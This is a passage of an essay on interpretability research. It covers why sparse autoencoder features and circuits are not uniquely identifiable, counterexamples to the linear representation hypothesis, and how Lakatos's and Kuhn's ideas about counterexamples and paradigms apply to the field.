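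They differ in the sparsity penalty. Say the network's six directions have length one and are at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is $h = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. With six latents, two are active with a value of 1 each, so the penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. With nine, the "blue square" direction must also have length one, which makes the latent's value $\sqrt{2}$:

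$$h = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

So if there is room for nine latents, training favours them. This doesn't depend much on the right angles, because the sum of two vectors is shorter than their combined lengths unless they point the same way.

Now suppose a later layer outputs the colour, using the same weights for every shape. The network then computes with colour and shape separately, so the six latents describe it better. The SAE's loss doesn't change, because it has no term for what later layers do.

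The number of possible combinations grows quickly, which limits the problem somewhat. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, an SAE would need 1,000 latents to cover every combination, instead of 30 simple ones. A real SAE probably has room for only the most common combinations, so we should expect a mixture of simple and combined latents.

### What identifiability requires

A set of latents is identifiable if it is the only one that fits, which depends on our assumptions as well as the data. For the coloured shapes, we get six latents if we look for the fewest in total and nine if we look for the fewest active at once, but we learn nothing about the network from either criterion.

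Even the six directions are not fully identifiable. Take any vector $v$, add it to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions:

$$(c_i + v) + (s_j - v) = c_i + s_j$$

Suppose a network represents each picture by adding a colour feature and a shape feature. If we add a fixed vector to every colour feature and subtract it from every shape feature, every activation stays the same, because every picture has exactly one colour and one shape. The data therefore can't determine which part of an activation represents colour and which represents shape. If the network represents a missing colour by adding nothing, an experimenter could settle this by showing it a shape with no colour, and the ambiguity would have been due only to too little evidence.

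### Training the same autoencoder twice

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. If there is only one set of features to find, two SAEs that differ only in their seed should both find it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two such SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they matched the two sets one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

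Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. But the latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

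Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report an agreement of 0.80 between seeds for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is the average cosine similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that match, and about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. The SAEs were also smaller, with about 16,000 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller SAEs agree more. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what a careful researcher can achieve than to what to expect from an arbitrary SAE. Agreement ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

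Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem on when SAEs are guaranteed to agree. Its conditions are that at most $k$ latents are active at a time, reconstruction is perfect, and no two different combinations of $k$ latents give the same activation. With enough suitably varied data, any two SAEs that meet these conditions must have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The nine-latent code for coloured shapes meets the last condition if $k = 1$ but not if $k = 2$, because "blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same activation as "blue circle" plus "red square". So the theorem can single out one set of latents only after someone has chosen $k$.

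The amount of data that the theorem asks for is also enormous. For $d$ latents it is:

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

With 16 latents and 3 active, $n$ is about 940,000 examples. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, it is more than $10^{360}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a test on synthetic data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions after training on 50,000 examples.

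Two SAEs can disagree without being wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its similarity to the true directions was 0.95, but two such SAEs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, several latents can match the same feature well, and each run ends up with a different selection.

### What the unstable latents have in common

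Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. To count a latent as reappearing, they required only that the other run have a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. The average probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

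The unstable latents matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable or unstable latents, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable groups still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words. More training reduced their number at first, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

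Unstable latents from different runs tend to occupy the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run describes that region with a different set of directions, and they built a synthetic example of how this can happen. The example has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of them lie in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. A typical direction from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, though SAEs could recover the plane itself. In GPT-2, the shared region has roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so finding it again is a weaker result than finding a plane.

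Stability also depends on the SAE's design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, the one in the coloured-shapes calculation, had almost no unstable latents, although they reconstructed activations less well. Paulo and Belrose had also found them more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. However, the penalty itself can produce stability. With the coloured shapes and nine latents, every seed could lead to the same nine directions, a set that the network does not compute with.

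### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of an SAE changes its latents too. In one early example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols) split into three in a larger SAE, including one that responded to letters and one that responded to digits. Larger SAEs might simply add detail to the latents that smaller ones find.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the smaller SAE had been missing the information in those latents, and rose if it already represented that information, which was now counted twice. They found many latents of both kinds. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones also represented much of the same information with different latents.

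Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square" in the coloured-shapes example (its cosine similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71). Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to split such latents into parts. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The "Einstein" direction can therefore be rebuilt from simpler ones, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 builds it that way, because the second SAE has its own size and sparsity constraint.

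A related problem is absorption. An SAE may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". If the direction for "lion" already includes the "starts with L" component, the general latent can stay inactive on "lion", which reduces the sparsity penalty. Anyone who trusts the general latent's label will then wrongly expect it to activate on "lion". Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between seeds, since longer training increases absorption but made their SAEs agree more.

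Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try sparse autoencoders of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether a unique and complete list of indivisible features exists.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

The same problem arises outside SAEs, when researchers look for whole algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

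There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps. For example:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values can differ. If both inputs are 1, both bracketed expressions are 1 in the top formula and 0 in the bottom one.

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything else and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical steps. The researchers also started with two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. To count as a perfect match, swapping those neurons' values between runs had to change the output exactly as the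 algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle, but this effect levelled off after about four functions. These networks are very different from language models, and the totals are inflated because any reading that fitted a neuron's values counted. Still, the criteria resemble those that researchers apply to larger models, and nobody has shown that they work better on those models.

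### Two causes, each sufficient

If 85 circuits work, the tests may be too weak to pick out the one the network uses. The network may also contain several routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. In that case, no single circuit is the real one, and better tests will not narrow the set down to one.

Removing parts of the network can help to tell these apart. Suppose that A and B are separate circuits that each compute the right answer when run alone:

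| What the experimenter removes | If the network uses only A | If A and B are each sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It works | It works |
| A | It fails | It works |
| B | It works | It works |
| A and B | It fails | It fails |

In the right-hand column, removing one circuit at a time has no effect, just as ablating one of many deception directions might have none. The same results would appear if B did nothing until A was removed and then took over. To rule that out, the experimenter has to measure what B contributes while A is still working.

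Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit on its own, which shows that the circuit is sufficient but not that the intact network depends on it. The network has only six hidden neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must share neurons, and they can't all be separate causes. Redundancy and weak tests probably both contribute to the result, but we don't know how much each does.

### When the map does the work

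Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether an algorithm matches a network. The experimenter applies a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activation. Some of the resulting numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm. The experimenter replaces those numbers with the corresponding ones from another run and reverses the map. If the output changes in nearly every trial as the algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does.

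Most researchers use a linear map, which amounts to rotating the axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild conditions. The network must solve the task and be large enough for the algorithm to fit. The set of possible inputs must be finite or countably infinite, as with text, and every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

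The reason is roughly that an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation, the map can in effect identify the input from its activation, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Millière raised this problem about contrived matchings, and there is now a proof of it.

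Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the task in which a model must work out whether Mary or John receives the book. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but a flexible map could still align them with an algorithm for it, and could even align untrained networks perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results before and after that point, while a linear map did well only once the model did.

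Some causal claims are still informative despite these results. The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and in one experiment the maps never did better than about 50% with a particular algorithm. The linear map also distinguished a capable model from an incapable one. But a researcher who relies on linear maps has to assume that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and could miss a variable encoded along a curve. If the researcher allows more complicated maps, there is no agreed limit on how complicated they can be.

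*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems implement computations far too easily if implementation is defined loosely enough. It also gives a reason not to want a perfect fit. On many accounts, a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. Suppose a network that compares shapes sometimes treats a square and a circle as the same. An algorithm that includes this quirk fits the network perfectly, but it counts the quirk as correct behavior. To say that the network got the shapes wrong, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

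### Realists, pluralists and sceptics

A realist can accept all these results and look for stricter tests. With the coloured shapes, for example, an experimenter could leave every green triangle out of both SAEs' training data. The SAE with combined latents would have no latent for green triangles and could not rebuild their activations exactly, but the SAE with six latents could, because it would already have "green" and "triangle". The experimenter could also add $c_{\text{blue}} - c_{\text{red}}$ to the activations for red circles, squares and triangles. If the later layer classified them all as blue, that would be evidence that the network handles colour separately from shape.

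For a real network, the best evidence that one set of features is the real one would be that methods with different biases find the same directions, and that those directions predict the effects of new interventions better than rival sets do. Agreement between runs with different random seeds is weaker evidence, because all the runs share the same loss. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

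Pluralists think that several sets can be right, each for its own purpose. Someone who wants to change the colour of a shape would choose the six latents, and someone who wants an alarm for blue squares would choose the nine. Pluralists compare this to choosing coordinates. A point at $(3, 4)$ is at $(5, 0)$ if we rotate the axes so that the first one points towards it, but it is 5 units from the origin either way. The comparison holds only if we can translate one set into the other and both predict the same result for every intervention. Finding such translations would be good evidence for pluralism. The two formulas for XOR don't meet this condition, because their intermediate steps differ. If the network contains both, it computes XOR redundantly, and a complete description would have to mention both.

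Several descriptions can fit equally well even when one of them is true. Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 particular features in a plane, and the SAEs failed to find them. Different runs described the same plane with different directions, which looks like a good case for the pluralist only if we ignore the features that were put there.

A sceptic would say that the features come from the method, not the network. Paulo and Belrose take a moderate version of this view, and recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. The sceptic's case would be stronger if the latents kept changing with the seed, the size and the sparsity penalty, if no translation connected the different sets, and if the same procedure gave equally stable latents for a network that had learned nothing. Much of the evidence on seeds and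 sizes supports the sceptic. But when Gerasimov and colleagues tested the last condition on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents largely disappeared. The stable latents in the trained model must therefore depend partly on what GPT-2 learned, though any one of them could still combine features that the network uses separately, such as a "blue square" latent in a network that computes with "blue" and "square".

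## When does a counterexample count against a concept?

Suppose researchers find a feature that no single direction captures. They could give up the claim that features are directions, limit it, or deny that what they found is a feature. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had much the same choices when they faced counterexamples to a formula about solids. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos used their arguments to study how people respond to counterexamples.

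### Euler's formula

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. Leonhard Euler noticed in the 1750s that the same sum seems to give 2 for every polyhedron:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

Augustin-Louis Cauchy later gave a proof:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face is missing, so the sum should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same.
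3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face. The sum again stays the same.
4. The last triangle gives $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

Then counterexamples turned up. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. A square picture frame, counting the mitred joints as edges, gives $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$.

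One response is to redefine "polyhedron". If a polyhedron is a connected surface, the hollowed cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and no longer counts against the formula. Lakatos called this monster-barring. The picture frame is still a polyhedron under the new definition, so a defender needs another definition to exclude it, and perhaps another after that. Redefining the term this way keeps the formula true but adds little to what we know about solids.

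A more cautious defender restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This is safe but excludes too much, since an L-shaped block isn't convex and still gives $12 - 18 + 8 = 2$. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with the frame.

Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. For the picture frame, the first step fails, because the frame will not lie flat after one face is removed. The repaired theorem covers every polyhedron that passes this step, including the L-shaped block. The repair also led mathematicians to show that, for a surface in one piece with $g$ holes through it, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is $2 - 2g$, which is 0 for the frame.

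A defender can also sometimes redescribe the counterexample. One star-shaped solid has 12 faces, each a five-pointed star, and gives $12 - 30 + 12 = -6$. If we count its visible triangles as the faces instead, it has 60 faces and gives $32 - 90 + 60 = 2$.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists have no proof to go back to, so Lakatos later proposed a different test for science. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of claims that they protect by adjusting other assumptions. An adjustment is progressive if it makes new predictions and observations then confirm at least some of them. A programme is degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate what people already know.

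Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. For Uranus, he calculated where the unknown planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. For Mercury, he proposed a planet closer to the Sun in 1859, which came to be called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for half a century and found nothing.

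So we can't judge a repair by its form alone. Vulcan was as reasonable a proposal as Neptune, and it took observations to show that only Neptune existed.

### From neurons to directions

In the 2010s, many interpretability researchers studied image networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons seemed to detect a single thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. Others responded to things with no obvious connection, such as a well-known neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, traces the first report of such "polysemantic" neurons in deep networks to 2016. Neuroscientists had described similar cells in brains much earlier, under the name "mixed selectivity".

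Researchers blamed the assumption that each feature has its own neuron, although a defender of single neurons could have restricted the claim to the neurons that fit it. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by representing each one as a direction that involves several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let three features have these directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

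$$a_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad a_2 = (-0.87,\ -0.5), \qquad a_3 = (0.87,\ -0.5)$$

The second neuron's value changes with all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. But if only the first feature is active, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that turns negative values into zero will keep only the first feature. If two features are active, they interfere, and the projection onto each one's direction is only 0.5. The scheme therefore depends on few features being active at once.

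Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far it can go. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, and later layers read them with linear probes, the number of dimensions that suffices grows only as:

$$k^2 \log m$$

Doubling the dimensions therefore squares the number of features the guarantee covers. They also proved that no arrangement can do much better. If later layers could use any decoding procedure, $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions would be enough, so doubling the number of active features would roughly double, rather than quadruple, the dimensions needed.

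The superposition hypothesis did predict something new. If neurons are polysemantic because features lie along other directions, a search for sparse directions should find units that are easier to describe than neurons. In 2023 two groups trained SAEs on language models and reported finding such units. The repair was progressive by Lakatos's test. The confirmation looks weaker now, since Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of latents from large random networks can score about as well as descriptions of latents from trained ones. But superposition also explains why the neurons are polysemantic, and excluding them would not have explained that.

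Researchers kept the concept of a feature but changed their hypothesis about where features are, from neurons to directions.

### Mine and yours

The new position is usually stated as "networks represent features as directions in activation space". Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this could refer to all features (the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis) or only some (the weak form). Counterexamples can refute only the strong form, and one genuine counterexample is enough.

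An early exception came from a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

The players alternate, so converting "mine" to "black" also requires information about whose turn it is. A stone is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. A linear probe cannot combine two separate signals in this way. The apparent exception came from describing the board in terms the network does not use. Similarly, the star-shaped solid is an exception only if its faces are counted as stars.

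The new description of the feature could be tested. Nanda and colleagues pushed activations along the new directions, and the network's predicted moves changed as they intended. If the description had not been testable, redescribing the feature until it fit could easily have been just a way of avoiding refutation.

### Days in a circle

Days of the week are harder to redescribe. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their directions and examined what each group represented together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the seven days in order around a circle, and another represented the months in the same way.

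If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day $n$ sits near this point in a plane:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

When the days of the week lie on a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn from any starting day. A single number cannot do this, because the projection onto any one direction rises and then falls around the circle, so adding two days increases it for some days and decreases it for others. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. By an approximate version of this standard, the circles of days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2.

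They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. For each prompt, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, about the same as guessing, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

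Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis replied that "linear" had never meant "one-dimensional". Engels and colleagues largely agree. Their revised hypothesis keeps the idea that an activation $x$ is a sum of features, but lets each feature $f_i$ be a short list of numbers, placed in its own small subspace by a matrix $V_i$:

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

The revision suggested a new prediction, that models should contain other features of this kind. Researchers have since reported that language models represent numbers along a spiral, but Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples in their own search and weren't sure why.

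Points between two days on the circle might also have meaning. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found that the activation for "Monday" shifted towards Sunday with "early" and towards Tuesday with "late". This looked like a successful prediction that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with more controls, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The shift was real but small, at most about 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push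 of equal size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They then looked for anything else that might fill the gaps. When a prompt left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, staying close to the line between the centre and one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words tended to shift all seven days together without rotating the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

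All this looks like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that the arrangement is meaningless. They tested only weekdays, which are discrete to begin with, and a code for colour might well be continuous. They also cite recent work suggesting that correlations in training data can produce such arrangements, and that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

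These results could help a defender of the strong hypothesis. If the gaps are empty, perhaps "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate features, each with its own direction, and the model has packed seven of them into a plane, as in the example with two neurons. The best-known counterexample would then be an ordinary case of superposition. But this explanation would need to pass a test like the one in Othello. For example, it might predict that seven separate probes explain the model's mistakes better than a position on a circle does.

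### Size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of exception. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running memory, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution to the memory. The researchers call this an onion representation because the positions form layers.

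A simplified version needs only one number. Let token A be $+1$ and token B be $-1$. Store the first token at full size and the second at a tenth:

| Sequence | Stored number | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 | A |
| A, B | 0.9 | B |
| B, A | −0.9 | A |
| B, B | −1.1 | B |

The first token is easy to read from the sign. The second token alternates A, B, A, B as the stored number falls, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. To recover the second token, the network has to identify the first, subtract it and decode what remains. Adding dimensions that carry the same number would not help a linear probe.

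The networks with 48 or 64 hidden units found only the onion solution. Those with 128 or more gave each position its own linear subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, although Csordás and colleagues note that these larger networks could also work with an onion-like mechanism.

The obvious defence is to restrict the claim to networks with enough room, or to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. So far this is like restricting Euler's formula to convex polyhedra. The restriction may be right, but it was chosen to exclude the exceptions already found. To make it progressive, someone would have to say how much room is enough and then predict, for instance, that a larger network will switch to an onion representation once the lists are long enough.

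### One hypothesis or several?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, September 2026) lists 11 papers that report supporting examples, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. Six report counterexamples, among them the circles, spirals and onions. One other paper found both supporting examples and counterexamples, depending on how often the training data mentioned the things together. Nearly 40 more papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

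This tally is biased toward linear features because researchers mostly look for them with linear tools. It does show how many studies depend on the hypothesis compared with how many test it.

The survey mainly objects that most researchers rely on the weak form, "some features are directions", which can survive any counterexample because a defender can always answer that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Taken literally, the weak form is a straightforward claim that one good example makes true, and there have been several. But researchers go wrong when they cite it to justify using a linear probe on a feature that nobody has checked, because knowing that some features are directions doesn't show whether the next one is.

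Lee and Canby's team propose replacing the slogan with separate claims. Each would name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear readout, with weights $W$ and offset $b$, keeps the average error within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, and $\ell$ measures the error. Testing the further claim that the model uses the feature requires an intervention. In Othello, "black or white" would fail the first test at any reasonable tolerance and "mine or yours" would pass, and we wouldn't need to decide whether either is a "real" feature.

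Claims of this kind are an improvement because they can be refuted, but each one covers a single feature in a single model, so even a long list of them would contain no general idea to test. Claims about *when* features are linear are more useful. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2025 that relations tend to be linear if the two things often appear together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not if they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. Like the repaired version of Euler's theorem, this claim includes a condition that anyone can check on a new case. Nobody yet knows whether frequency is the cause.

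There is also an unexplained mismatch between theory and experiment. The mathematical arguments for linearity apply to a model's final layer, where the model multiplies by a matrix to produce scores for the next token. But experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and several of the counterexamples come from the final layer.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that there was never one hypothesis. Some researchers mean that adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the feature, others that a linear probe can read it, and others that activations are sums of feature directions. These claims can come apart. Suppose that the vector that changes a feature and the probe that reads it are both $(1, 1)$, and that we rewrite the network so that the first number in each activation is twice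 as large and the next layer compensates. The network computes exactly the same outputs. But now:

$$\text{vector: } (1, 1) \to (2, 1), \qquad \text{probe: } (1, 1) \to (0.5,\ 1)$$

The probe's reading of the vector is still 2, since $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 2$, but the probe and the vector no longer point in the same direction. Whether they do depends on the scale of the axes, so a researcher who compares their directions is assuming a scale, usually without mentioning it.

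Yao and colleagues also regard the circle of weekdays as compatible with linearity, whereas the survey counts it as evidence against the strong form. Both are right by their own definitions. The table uses the simplified one-number onion to show how the verdict depends on the version of the claim.

| Version of the claim | Days in a circle | Onion |
|---|---|---|
| Some features are directions | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
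| Every feature has its own direction | Conflicts, unless each day is a separate feature | Conflicts |
| Every feature has its own small subspace | Fits | Conflicts |
| Activations are sums of fixed vectors, one for each active feature | Fits | Fits |
| A linear probe can pick out every feature | Fits | Conflicts |

The onion fits the fourth version because $+1$ and $+0.1$ are both fixed vectors, one for "A in first place" and one for "A in second place". It conflicts with the fifth because the two vectors lie along the same line. Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing features linearly and being able to read them linearly, and their bounds show that the second is a substantially stronger requirement.

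We should ask which version of the concept a counterexample contradicts and which methods depend on that version. For example, SAEs reconstruct activations as sums of feature directions, but they find the latents with a mostly linear encoder. The encoder could therefore fail on an onion representation even if the activation is such a sum.

### Crisis and parameter decomposition

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), was less interested than Lakatos in judging individual repairs. He thought scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, and set aside results that don't fit. If enough of these anomalies build up, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start to argue about basic assumptions. This crisis ends when most of them move to a new paradigm.

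Sharkey applies this to interpretability. He argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, though people often say it doesn't have one yet. The inherited ideas include that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation. Within this paradigm he sees two "waves", or small paradigms. The first studied neurons, and polysemantic neurons put it into crisis. The second began around 2022 with superposition and SAEs, and he thinks it entered a crisis in 2025.

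His list of anomalies includes the splitting and absorption of latents. He also thinks researchers lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, a way to tell where one multi-dimensional feature ends and another begins, and an explanation of why features have the geometry they do. It isn't clear what it means for a representation to be spread over several layers, either. Mixed results from using SAEs for practical tasks added to the discontent.

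Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition, which he and his colleagues have been developing, could be part of the next wave. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations as an SAE does, into components that are each meant to carry out one mechanism. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and any one input should require as few of them as possible.

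A layer with two inputs shows the idea. Its weights could be split in either of these ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits add up correctly. If the input is $(1, 0)$, one component of the left-hand split can be removed without changing anything, but both components of the right-hand split are needed. The method therefore selects the left-hand split, which treats the layer as two separate mechanisms.

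Sharkey would then treat mechanisms as the basic units and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. He expects this to settle where a multi-dimensional feature ends, because it would end where its mechanism does. He also expects less feature splitting, because components have to add up to a fixed set of weights, while an SAE can always be given more latents.

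Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, replied by copying Sharkey's argument and replacing "parameter" with "activation", and it read just as well. Someone who defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations could also claim to have finally defined a feature, so Shai doubted that the change was fundamental. He added that most researchers who call features the basic units already assume that a representation counts only if it plays a role in the mechanism, which is why they run interventions. He also suspects that the framework taken from neuroscience is at fault. For several years, researchers have had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on, and he thinks their limited progress is weak evidence against the framework.

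Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave. He expects it to resemble the work it grew out of, because its purpose is to solve that work's problems. When Shai asked what researchers should do differently if the field has a paradigm, Sharkey said he wasn't sure it made much practical difference.

Shai's substitution shows that the definition alone gains little. Requiring the components to add up to the weights is a real difference, but it guarantees less than it seems to, because a single component containing the whole network also meets the requirement. The method's value therefore depends on whether the search finds components that are few and simple. By Lakatos's test, parameter decomposition would have to remove the known anomalies and also predict something better than SAEs can, such as which abilities a model loses when someone deletes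 a component. In June 2025 Sharkey wrote that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show in practice that they resolve the anomalies.

His history has a weakness, which he partly admits by calling it vague and subjective. If every change of method counts as a small paradigm shift, Kuhn's pattern will fit almost any active field. Researchers' discontent also isn't evidence about networks, and may mostly reflect how much they had hoped for.

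### Can anomalies retire a concept that has no rival?

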